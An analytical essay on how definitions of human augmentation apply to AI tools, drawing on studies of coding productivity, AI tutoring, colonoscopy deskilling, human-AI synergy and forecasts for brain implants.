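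Directing agents is clearly a skill, but people don't necessarily get it from the agents. Suppose a manager picks the better of two plans 80% of the time. If she used to see one pair of plans a week and her agents now produce twenty pairs, her judgement affects twenty decisions instead of one, which makes it more valuable even if it is no more accurate. Her judgement might also improve because she gets far more practice, or get worse if she is too hurried to read the plans properly.

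What a person can do without the model is a poor measure of their skill at using one, just as a conductor's skill can't be tested without an orchestra. A fairer test would give two people the same model and the same job, then compare the results. Any consistent difference would come from the people. A novice and a grandmaster relaying AlphaGo's moves would score the same, whereas two people asking a model to help with a contract might get very different results.

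### Who deserves the credit

Nyholm's own test is whether the user deserves credit. He draws on Hannah Maslen and colleagues, who argue that praise typically requires special effort, a particular talent, a significant sacrifice or some other excellence that sets a person apart. Following AlphaGo's instructions or typing a short prompt involves none of these. Nyholm once asked ChatGPT what Martin Heidegger would think about the ethics of AI, and judged the resulting essay better than anything he could have written on the spot. A teacher who admires such an essay from a student will stop admiring it once she learns that ChatGPT wrote it.

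The test works well when credit is a matter of degree. The letter-writer who rejects half a draft deserves some credit for the letter. The agent's owner deserves a little credit for asking a good question, and more if she catches a serious mistake in the report.

But people can have an ability without getting credit for using it. Reading is an ability, yet nobody praises an adult for reading a street sign, because nearly everyone can do it. An enhancement that everybody had would no longer set anyone apart, so the test has the same trouble with common improvements as definitions based on what is normal. A gene edit for memory raises another difficulty, because the person who has it did nothing to earn the improvement. Nyholm can fairly reply that this person may still deserve praise for what she does with her better memory.

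The test is therefore more useful for finding out who did the work than whether someone has become more able. In a school the two questions are closely linked, since pupils do exercises mainly for practice. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025) argue in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts* that generative AI risks reducing students' cognitive activity because it is likely to substitute for that activity.

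### Augmentation and automation

Economists use "augmentation" in a different sense, usually in contrast with automation. A technology automates a task when it does the task in place of a worker. It augments the worker when she still does the task but does it better or faster. By these definitions, AlphaGo automated the choice of moves, and a man placed the stones for it. The distinction concerns jobs and wages, so economists can use it without deciding where a mind ends.

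Economists disagree about whether language models will mostly replace workers. Askitas (2025), in *Notes on a World with Generative AI*, contrasts writers such as Daron Acemoglu, who warn that they will, with others who expect new roles for people even as machines take over some mental tasks. Askitas sees the models as the latest stage in a long history of outsourcing human functions, from digestion to muscle power to thinking.

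The distinction can greatly affect wages. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026) describes a model by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues in which all the wages paid for a task go to the owners of capital once the task is fully automated. In their "substantial" scenario for 2030, AI does three-quarters of its work without a human partner, and wages fall from 60% of national income to 56.1%. In their "extreme" scenario, AI does 90% of its work without a human partner, and wages fall to 45.2% of income. AI also takes on more tasks in the extreme scenario, so the higher automation rate explains only part of the difference. The economists offer these scenarios for comparison, not as forecasts.

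One use of a model can be both automation and augmentation. An agent that compares suppliers automates the comparison. It also augments its owner's work as a whole, because she spends the day on something else and gets more done, though the freelance researcher she would otherwise have hired loses a day's pay.

### How Anthropic sorts conversations

Anthropic's Economic Index tracks how people use Claude and applies the economists' distinction to individual conversations. It sorts them into five types and combines these into two groups:

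| Type of conversation | What the user does | Group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directive | Hands over a task, such as translating a document | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task, then asks for changes, such as a more casual email | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works through a task with Claude in rounds | Augmentation |
| Validation | Gets feedback from Claude on work | Augmentation |
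| Learning | Asks Claude to explain something | Augmentation |

Augmentation and automation have been about equally common on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic (2026) classified 52% of conversations in November 2025 as augmentation and 45% as automation. In the previous report, automation led by 49% to 47%. By February 2026, augmentation had risen to 53%, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening*.

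These categories describe the form of a conversation better than its effect on the user. Asking for an explanation counts as augmentation even if the user soon forgets it. A user who has the model revise an email four times, giving a good reason each time, may have done more thinking, but her conversation counts as automation. The percentages are also based on the number of conversations, not hours, so a two-line question counts as much as an afternoon's work.

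Anthropic reports that coding has been moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. The share of augmentation on Claude.ai could therefore hold steady even if overall use shifted heavily towards automation.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that people delegate more to Claude in some products than in others. In the company's chat and Cowork products, the typical conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of exchange. In Claude Code, the typical session that produced one contained a single human prompt. The requests were similar, so whether Claude acts more like an extension of the writer or more like a hired writer can depend on the product. Anthropic also rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, and about two-thirds of that difference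 came from people delegating more of the same tasks.

A model can do more work without the person doing less. In conversations about tasks from better-paid occupations, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn as it did for tasks from the worst-paid third, and users also took 1.53 times as many turns. People were still closely involved, at least in the most valuable work in those chats.

### Freelance work

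*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how well AI agents can work on their own. It gives them real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. This test is close to the hired-expert comparison. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, and gives about 21% for two other leading models.

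That is a sixteenfold increase in thirteen months. It measures what agents can do alone, not how often people let them. But use has grown too, at least at Anthropic, where Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% by August, according to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*. "Leading" here means carrying out a task from start to finish under human supervision.

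The definitions diverge as agents improve in this way. An agent that succeeds sixteen times as often augments its owner far more under the performance definition. On the independence view, it is becoming a better contractor and is no more an extension of its owner's mind than before.

How much work is left for the client depends on the model's success rate. At 41%, she can expect about four good projects out of ten, and she has to work out which four. That takes much of the knowledge she would need to judge a human professional. If the rate reached 99%, she could accept the work unread, as Theodore does with his investments, and her main contribution would be deciding what to ask for.

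## What users can do with a model and without it

A client who accepts an agent's report unread adds nothing to it, and one who corrects it badly makes it worse. To tell which has happened, someone has to know how well the AI would have done by itself. Call that score *M*. Together with the person's own scores before she had the device (*B*), while using it (*A*) and after losing it (*R*), it gives three quantities:

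- gain in performance = *A* − *B*
- human-AI synergy = *A* − (the higher of *B* and *M*)
- gain in capacity = *R* − *B*

Suppose a woman scores 60 on a test by herself, a model scores 80 by itself, and the two together score 75. The model raises her score by 15, so it augments her on the performance definition. But the synergy is −5, because the pair scored 5 points lower than the model alone. She could have scored 80 by copying the model's answers, so her changes did more harm than good. An employer deciding whether to keep her in the job would care about the synergy, even though the 15-point gain is what matters to her.

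If she copied everything from the model, her gain would rise to 20 and the synergy would rise to zero. Her result would be better, but she would contribute nothing to it, like the man who placed AlphaGo's stones. Neither number predicts how well she will do later without the model.

### Pairs that lose to the machine

Researchers were running such experiments before ChatGPT existed. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 of them, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that reported how well the person and the AI each did alone and how well they did together, which gave 370 comparisons. To compare results across tests with different scales, they divided each difference by the spread of the scores (its standard deviation).

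People with AI beat people alone by 0.64 on this measure. If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person did better than about 74% of unassisted people. But the human-AI pairs did worse, by 0.23, than whichever partner was better alone, so on average there was no synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues call the gain over people alone "human augmentation", so they are using the performance definition.

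The averages hide a large difference between two groups of experiments. Where the person was better than the AI, the pair beat both of them, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the pair fell short of the AI by 0.54. One research team happened to find both results with the same design and an AI of the same accuracy:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
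| Identifying birds in photos | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Synergy was possible on the hotel reviews too. If the person's mistakes and the AI's were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 12% of reviews (45% of 27%), so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored about 88%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are bad at a task are also bad at telling when to overrule the AI. That seems to me the right reading of these two rows, though the experiments didn't test it directly.

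Two popular remedies, showing people the AI's explanation and showing how confident it was, made no significant difference on average. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Only three experiments divided the work in advance so that the person and the AI each did the part they were better at.

These results are partly out of date because most of the experiments used older systems that picked from a fixed set of options, such as real or fake. Only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creating something, which is what people mostly use language models for. In those comparisons, the pairs beat the better partner by 0.19, but with so few of them this could be chance. But as models improve and *M* rises above *B* on more tasks, more pairs end up in the group that did worse than the AI alone.

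### Code written and software released

Programmers are among the heaviest users of current models, and two large studies in 2026 measured how much more they produce with them. Neither study tested the AI alone, so they can show a gain in performance but not synergy.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues check before they go into the product. The study compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after they started using AI, and accounted for other changes at the company by using colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed as a comparison group.

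The company got close to its target after ten months. A developer's output rose by about 12% when she started using AI, kept rising with practice, and doubled after roughly nine months. With stricter controls for the calendar month, output rose to about 1.5 times its starting level. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the increase. The added pull requests were larger than the old ones, so developers weren't simply cutting their work into smaller pieces.

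Quality held up on the available measures, as developers didn't have to undo or later fix a larger share of changes. But each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to check. Automated reviewers soon covered more of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. By the end, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as written by AI.

The main weakness is that developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so He and colleagues are confident about the direction of the effect but not its exact size. The company also paid for unlimited use, which makes its gain closer to an upper bound than an industry average. Still, the gain differs greatly from an older, often-quoted result they cite, in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI.

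Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, asked how much of the extra code written with AI tools becomes software that anyone can use. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, which are saved sets of changes, by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

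The gain from the coding tools shrank at each stage from writing code to releasing software. With all the tools combined, lines of code rose more than seventeenfold, commits rose 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on rose 50%, and releases of finished software rose 30%. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in the use of new apps during their first three months.

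Their explanation is that a person still has to do some of the stages, and that fast code can't substitute for slow reviewing. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is low when more of one input does little to replace another. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25. In a simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, output is

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

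where *X* is the amount of code coming in and *H* is human effort. If both start at 1, then *Y* is 1. Raising *X* to 2.8, which is a 180% increase, raises *Y* to only 1.24. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it to no more than 1.26 unless people also did more, or AI took over some of their part.

The main weakness is that the researchers could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. They also couldn't see software that companies write for their own use. But the gap between the 180% increase in commits and the 30% increase in releases is large enough to cast doubt on the claim that a model "triples" a programmer's performance. If her job is to release software, the model augments her by about 30%.

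The two studies also differ on who gains. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes an analysis of about 160,000 developers, with data up to the end of 2024. It found that beginners used AI most but that the productivity gains went to seasoned programmers. He and colleagues, whose data from one company ran to April 2026, found about the same gain at every level of seniority. The tools had changed a lot by then, but the setting was also different.

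Nobody in these studies took the tools away, so they don't measure *R*. One worry is that a team may gradually lose its shared understanding of its own system, which the researcher Storey calls "cognitive debt", according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). A company where AI writes most of the code and reviewers approve it without comment seems a likely place for this, but output figures wouldn't reveal it until something broke.

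### A maths class with the laptops closed

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) took the tool away before the exam. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the details. Nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school took part in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat an exam on very similar problems without any help.

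Only the practice differed. One group of classes had books and notes. Another also had a plain chat with GPT-4, much like ChatGPT. The rest had a guarded tutor, which used the same model but came with the correct solutions, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints and hold back the answer. These are the average scores out of 100, with the differences adjusted for things like earlier grades and the teacher:

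| Help during practice | Practice | Exam without help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain GPT-4 chat | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chat raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The guarded tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores. But pupils with the plain chat didn't think they had learned less, and those with the guarded tutor thought it had raised their exam scores.

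The practice scores also roughly illustrate a lack of synergy between people and a language model. GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when Bastani and colleagues sent it the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?" The pupils alone scored about 28, the model alone about 51, and the two together about 42. The 9-point gap between the model alone and the two together is approximate, because graders marked the pupils on a rubric while the model's answers were counted only as right or wrong.

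Bastani and colleagues conclude that the main problem was pupils using GPT-4 as a crutch when they should have been practising. The model was wrong half the time, so it might instead have harmed pupils by teaching them wrong methods. If so, exam scores should have fallen most on the topics where it made the most errors. There was no clear sign of this for errors of logic, which were by far the more common kind.

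The experiment took place at one school, and pupils sat the exam straight after the practice, so it can't show what they knew a month later. GPT-4 is now very old, and a better model might have taught them more, but a model that is always right also makes it easier to get by without learning. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pooled studies of university students, found no significant difference between versions of ChatGPT, even though the later one was clearly better at reasoning.

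There is some evidence of a longer-lasting effect. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their AI use, describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could do for them, and they later did worse on those problems under supervision. Because the analysis compares periods and types of problem, it is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it covers a much longer time than a single lesson.

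### Essays and brain waves

Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) made the term "cognitive debt" famous with their study *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 54 people as they wrote essays. According to *PAUSE*, those using ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays, and had trouble recalling what they had written. In the last session, people who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it and remained less engaged.

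*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* points out that only 18 people took part in that last session. The claim about what remains after the model is removed rests on a third of an already small sample. If the people who came back differed from those who didn't, or if two or three were having a bad day, the result could easily change. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue for a more conservative interpretation in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*.

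Weaker connectivity while using ChatGPT also doesn't show that people have lost any ability, since it is expected if the model does some of the work. A person riding a bus uses her legs less than someone walking, but a recording of her muscles on the bus wouldn't show that she had become a worse walker. To find a loss of ability, researchers have to test it directly. The trouble with recall is better evidence because it concerns something people could or couldn't do, but people can forget an essay they barely wrote without losing the ability to write.

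### Doctors who look for polyps

The best-known evidence of people's skills getting worse comes from medicine and doesn't involve language models. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Image-recognition software can draw a box around a suspicious spot on the screen.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared only colonoscopies done without the software, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4%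 after.

This was an observational study, and other things also changed that winter. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Busier doctors might find fewer adenomas with or without software, and the new patients might have had fewer to find. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but couldn't adjust for every other difference. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if those earlier rates were partly luck.

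With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. That was higher than the unaided rate in the same months but lower than the unaided rate before the software arrived, though the second difference could be chance. If it's real, it's a problem for the many trials that have found a benefit from the software by comparing it with doctors working unaided in the same period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of that benefit may come from the unaided doctors having got worse.

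A newer trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 doctors in Norway work without the software, then with it, then without it again, for 5,013 colonoscopies in all. They counted how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After |
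| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the software. The apparent lasting gain in their later rate of 36.3% almost disappears once the analysis adjusts for which doctors did the examinations. The experienced doctors didn't change significantly at any stage. In the last phase, three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer, so the trial could have missed a modest change in either direction.

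Both studies may be right. In Poland the doctors still had the software on other days, whereas in Norway it had been removed. Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish effect could fade after the software is removed, which would make it more like inattention than a loss of skill. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence that using AI makes doctors perform worse without it, and found only the Polish study.

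Learning with the software might even help doctors work without it later. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with it later did better on their own than doctors who had trained conventionally. But the study used existing records and included only six doctors, so differences in talent could account for the result.

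### Tutors that withhold the answer

If the crutch explanation is right, a model that makes pupils do the work should leave them better off. Two large randomised trials reported in 2026 tested this with AI built to guide pupils rather than just give answers.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half the classrooms used a learning-focused version of Gemini in about half their lessons, while the other half had ordinary lessons. An outside firm wrote and ran the tests. The Gemini classrooms scored 0.258 standard deviations higher, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th.

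These pupils used Gemini very differently from those at the Turkish school. They shared a device between two, worked from questions their teacher had prepared, and discussed the topic as a class afterwards. Only 5% of conversations were mainly attempts to get an answer, and Gemini gave a direct solution in about 2% of its messages. The teachers were so involved that the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the model.

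The estimate is also imprecise, as the true effect could plausibly be as small as 0.03 or as large as 0.49. The company that makes Gemini ran the trial. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record experiments, lists 1,637 pupils at the final test and 1,423 in the balanced panel, presumably those who sat both tests. Pupils already strong in maths gained most, so the lessons probably widened the gap within each class.

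*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a longer trial, run over two school years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils who were behind in maths already had daily remedial sessions. In randomly chosen grades, these pupils spent the sessions on Khan Academy, a website with exercises and videos, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The other grades carried on with teachers and other software. The Khan Academy grades gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year.

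Earlier research suggests the website would have produced about the same result without the tutor. Nearly every pupil tried Khanmigo, but a typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of the days she practised, and in only 17% of the sessions in which she made a mistake. Most messages were a word or two, or a click on a suggested prompt. The trial does show that access to a tutor does little for pupils who don't use it. But because pupils got the website and the tutor together, it can't rule out that the tutor helped the few who used it properly.

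The same kind of model lowered exam scores in one country, raised test scores in another, and went largely unused in a third. I think what the pupils were doing mattered more than which model they had, because in Turkey the guarded tutor and the plain chat ran on the same one.

### The removal test

One could conclude that a device augments a person only if some of the benefit remains after the person loses the device. By this test, Gemini counted as augmentation in Sierra Leone, but the plain chat used by the Turkish pupils did not.

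But glasses also fail a test that requires the benefit to last after the device is removed. A short-sighted man who takes off his glasses sees as badly as he did before he bought them, yet they helped him while he wore them. A cochlear implant also stops helping when its wearer takes off the outer part at night. Glasses and cochlear implants may count as therapy because they restore an ability that most people have. Binoculars and night vision goggles aren't therapy, but their benefit also ends when the user stops using them.

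Implants do even worse on the removal test. The relay implant fails as soon as its connection drops, and a memory implant fails once somebody switches it off. A pill fails the next morning, when it has worn off. A gene edit passes only because nobody can take it out. Anyone who defines augmentation as a change in the body would therefore have to give up most of their own examples to use the removal test against language models.

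Education most easily passes the test of whether a person can still do a task without the model. Schools use this test because it is a good way to find out whether someone has learned something, but it is a poor measure of whether a tool augments them. A school has good reason to care that a pupil can't do algebra without the model, but someone who wants a letter translated may not care whether they could translate it themselves.

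### No lasting gain and worse than before

A stronger objection is that some devices leave their users below where they started. "No lasting gain" means that *R* is about equal to *B*, as with glasses. "Worse than before" means that *R* is lower than *B*. People often quote the studies above as if they all showed the second, but most of them didn't compare people with their own earlier ability:

| Study | Who the comparison was with | Result without AI |
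| --- | --- | --- |
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chat | Pupils who practised without AI | Worse |
| Bastani and colleagues, guarded tutor | Pupils who practised without AI | No clear difference |
| Google and Fab AI | Classes with ordinary lessons | Better |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Remedial classes without Khanmigo | Slightly better |
| Orzeszko and colleagues | Doctors who trained without AI | Better |
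| Pedersen and colleagues | The same doctors earlier | No clear change |
| Budzyń and colleagues | The same doctors earlier | Worse |

Only the Polish study found that people did worse than they had before. It concerned image recognition by doctors who were still using the software on other days. The Norwegian trial is the clearest case of no lasting gain, since the less experienced doctors improved with the software but had no detectable benefit once it was gone.

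The Turkish result differs from both. The pupils with the plain chat learned less than their classmates, but they may still have known more at the end of the session than at the start. Missing out on learning can matter more to a child than forgetting, because she may never build the ability at all. The problem hardly arises for an adult who already knows algebra, and there is so far little evidence that a language model makes her worse at it.

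Suppose that it does, though. In the example at the start, the woman scored 60 alone and 75 with the model, and suppose that she now scores 55 without it. Whether she is better off depends on how often she has it. If she has the model for a share *p* of her tasks, her average is 75*p* + 55(1 − *p*), which equals her old score of 60 when *p* is 25%. More generally, the break-even share is

*p* = (*B* − *R*) / (*A* − *R*)

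Someone with a phone in her pocket has the model far more than a quarter of the time, so on average she comes out ahead. The formula gives a different answer for the Polish doctors, if one takes their figures at face value. Their rate was 28.4% before they had the software, and afterwards 25.3% with it and 22.4% without it. The break-even share is therefore more than 200%, so even using the software all the time wouldn't have made up for the loss.

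An average treats all tasks as equally important, but those a person has to do without the model may matter most, such as an exam or an emergency during a power cut. The formula also assumes that *A* stays the same while *R* falls, which is doubtful when the user has to check the model's work. A pupil who can't do the problem herself may not notice that GPT-4's answer is wrong, and a doctor who has stopped looking carefully may not see a polyp that the software missed.

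## How the definition changes the timeline

People who can no longer spot a model's mistakes won't be much help in keeping AI under control. Some who worry about this hope humans can become more capable before AI overtakes them, perhaps through implants or genetics. Whether that could happen in time depends heavily on the definition of human augmentation, which began in prehistory under the widest definition and may never happen under the narrowest.

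### Which event would settle it

Each definition turns "when will augmentation arrive?" into a question about a particular event.

| Definition | Event that would settle it | Has it happened? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance, on any task | Someone does better with an external tool | Yes, in prehistory |
| Performance, with large gains on most mental work | The public gets one tool that helps with nearly any subject | Yes, with language models since late 2022 |
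| Extended mind | Someone relies on a device as Otto relies on his notebook | For some people, with no shared date |
| Bodily, by any means | A drug improves a healthy person's thinking | Yes, with coffee at the latest |
| Bodily, by a built-in device | A healthy person chooses an implant to become more able | As an experiment, but not as a product |
| Bodily, by raising the brain's own capacity | A healthy adult's unaided reasoning rises well above the human range | No |

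The date could arguably be a year or two earlier than 2022, since OpenAI was selling access to an earlier model in 2020, or a year or two later, since the first version of ChatGPT made many mistakes.

Whether the implant event has already happened depends on how it is defined. If a healthy person only has to have an implant, the volunteer with the robotic arm whom Bostrom and Sandberg describe met the definition years ago. If the implant has to give the person an ability that fingers and voice don't already provide, nobody has shown this yet.

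"Well above the human range" is vague too. IQ tests score people relative to one another, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If scores follow a bell curve exactly, the highest of eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195, but no test can measure that because too few people score that high to provide a comparison. A better sign would be someone regularly solving problems that unaided experts had all failed to solve.

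Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, use both wide and narrow senses of enhancement. Their list of enhancements includes phones, diaries and the internet, which already existed, but they add that they are not suggesting AI-based brain enhancements will be commonplace in the 2020s. These claims are consistent because they keep the two kinds separate. Quoting a date without saying which kind it refers to causes confusion.

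Even a successful product might not augment its buyer. In one thought experiment, a clinic in 2045 sells "Merge", a series of brain enhancements that moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. Some philosophers hold that a person is essentially her body and brain. If they are right, the customer doesn't survive the treatment, so whatever runs in the cloud at the end, however brilliant, is not an improved version of her.

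### An average that nobody believes

Suppose a survey asks how likely it is that human augmentation will be in wide use by 2030. Of the respondents, 40% count phones and chatbots, and answer 100%. The other 60% are thinking of brain implants, and answer 10%. The average is

0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 10% = 46%

This would mislead a reader into thinking that experts give the technology roughly even odds. None of them does, because some are certain about one technology and the rest are doubtful about another.

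Repeating the survey makes the problem worse. If chatbots have become more familiar and 60% of respondents now read the question broadly, the average rises to 64%. A newspaper could report that expectations had jumped 18 points in a year, although nobody had changed their mind about any technology. If instead everyone thinking of implants in the original survey had doubled their estimate to 20%, a real change in opinion, the average would have risen by only six points.

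The median, or middle answer, doesn't help, because it would be 10% in the original survey and 100% in the repeat. Asking for a year instead of a probability has the same problem, because people who read the definition broadly will answer "already".

### What forecasters were asked

Forecasting sites mostly avoid this problem by defining events precisely enough to check later whether they happened. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the FDA grant market approval for a brain-computer interface (BCI)* (2025) counted only approval, by the end of 2030, of an implant whose documents expressly include use by able-bodied people. It excluded headsets and approvals limited to research or to a specific medical purpose. The crowd's final forecast, in February 2025, was 6%.

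Such exact wording can miss what people care about. American doctors may generally use an approved device for purposes its label doesn't mention, as they do with drugs. Suppose the Food and Drug Administration approves an implant for people with ALS, and a surgeon then gives one to a healthy person. That person could count as augmented under the bodily definition, but the answer to the forecasting question would still be no. Policy Horizons Canada (2025), a government foresight body, thinks that products that turn thought into text without surgery could be on sale within ten years. Millions of people could be using headphones to type by thought by 2035 without changing the answer to the RAND question.

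Forecasts for one technology can also differ by decades, depending on the stage they concern:

- A first human recipient. Jgalt (2022), in *When will Neuralink first implant a brain-machine interface device*, put this question to forecasters on the site Metaculus. Their estimate was August 2024, and it happened on 28 January 2024.
- Sale to the general public. In Metaculus' *When will the US FDA grant Neuralink permission to sell and implant* (2020), the estimate from 86 forecasters stood at October 2034 in late 2025.
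- Use as common as smartphones. The estimate in Metaculus' *When will Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCI) reach smartphone-level market penetration?* (2024) is April 2066, but it comes from only five people, and the middle half of their combined forecast runs from 2046 to 2094.

The RAND and Metaculus forecasts for approval are hard to reconcile. If Neuralink can sell to general consumers, then some implant has been approved for healthy people. The Metaculus crowd gave even odds of such a sale by October 2034, so it should give the RAND event at least a 50% chance by then. Combined with RAND's 6% by the end of 2030, that would put at least 44% of the probability into less than four years. This is possible, since approval might follow soon after large trials in patients. But different people answered the two questions at different times, so there may be no one who holds both views.

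Small differences in wording also matter. The estimate for Metaculus' *When will Elon Musk have any device, such as a brain-machine interface* (2019) is August 2036. As worded, a stimulator to treat a tremor would count, so the forecast is partly about Musk's health in his sixties. exmateriae (2024) asked whether humans would communicate through telepathy by 2050, and forecasters gave it 60%. Bostrom and Sandberg's volunteer had already exchanged simple signals with another implant, which a generous reader might call telepathy, but anyone who takes the word to mean passing whole thoughts between minds is forecasting something much harder.

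Surveys of the public tend to name devices too. The Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) asked Americans separately about brain chips, gene editing and robotic exoskeletons, and put its questions about AI in a different group, so respondents had no way to count a chatbot as an enhancement.

### Two defence texts from 2025

Two texts on military augmentation, published within a few months of each other, reached nearly opposite conclusions. Kirsty Milne and Neil Eisenstein, orthopaedic surgeons in the British Army, argue in Wavell Room's *Military Human Augmentation* that such augmentation is "still some way off". The Belfer Center report describes the technologies as rapidly evolving from experimental concepts into "field-ready tools".

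Milne and Eisenstein reviewed the research on improving soldiers' physical performance. They found that only exoskeletons and remote monitoring of the body were well advanced. Almost no research on humans covered gene editing, implants or permanent tissue replacement, and nobody knew which genetic changes would make a soldier's muscles stronger. They judged these technologies to be many years, if not decades, from being useful in war.

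The Belfer Center team used the British planners' broad definition but said it would focus on improvements beyond the biological limit. Its list still includes cochlear implants, drugs such as modafinil, and AI systems that support decisions. If these count, some augmentation is already in use.

Part of the disagreement is about how to classify the same items. Milne and Eisenstein list drugs that manage the need for sleep among the alternatives to augmentation, along with vaccines, body armour and vehicles. The Belfer Center counts one such drug, modafinil, as cognitive augmentation. A soldier who takes a pill to stay awake is therefore evidence that augmentation is already here by the Belfer Center's definition, whereas Milne and Eisenstein would treat the pill as a reason augmentation is unnecessary.

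But they also disagree about the evidence, and no choice of definition would settle that. The Belfer Center points to exoskeletons that soldiers have tried in combat simulations. Milne and Eisenstein respond to claims like this by arguing that studies measure success in too many different ways for anyone to compare the suits. They also say that results from suits plugged into outside power will shrink once the suits carry their own batteries, and that help with lifting can make walking harder.

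They also doubt that armies need stronger soldiers when uncrewed vehicles can achieve the same effect for orders of magnitude less money. They accept that cognitive or social augmentation may matter more strategically than physical augmentation ever would. Because they reviewed only physical augmentation, their conclusion that it is "still some way off" hardly applies to a commander with a language model.

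### Neuralink's dates

In April 2017 Musk told the blog Wait But Why that Neuralink hoped to have a product for people with severe brain injuries in about four years. He thought people without disabilities would be able to use such devices in about eight to ten years, depending on regulators and how well the devices worked in patients. In July 2019 he said he hoped to put one in a human patient by the end of 2020.

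| Event | Target | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First human patient | End of 2020 | January 2024 |
| Product for patients | About 2021 | Still experimental in November 2026 |
| Use by people without disabilities | About 2025 to 2027 | Not by November 2026 |

The first patient came three years after the company's target but seven months before the forecasters' estimate. This is only one event, but it is a reason to discount the company's targets without assuming that it will never reach them.

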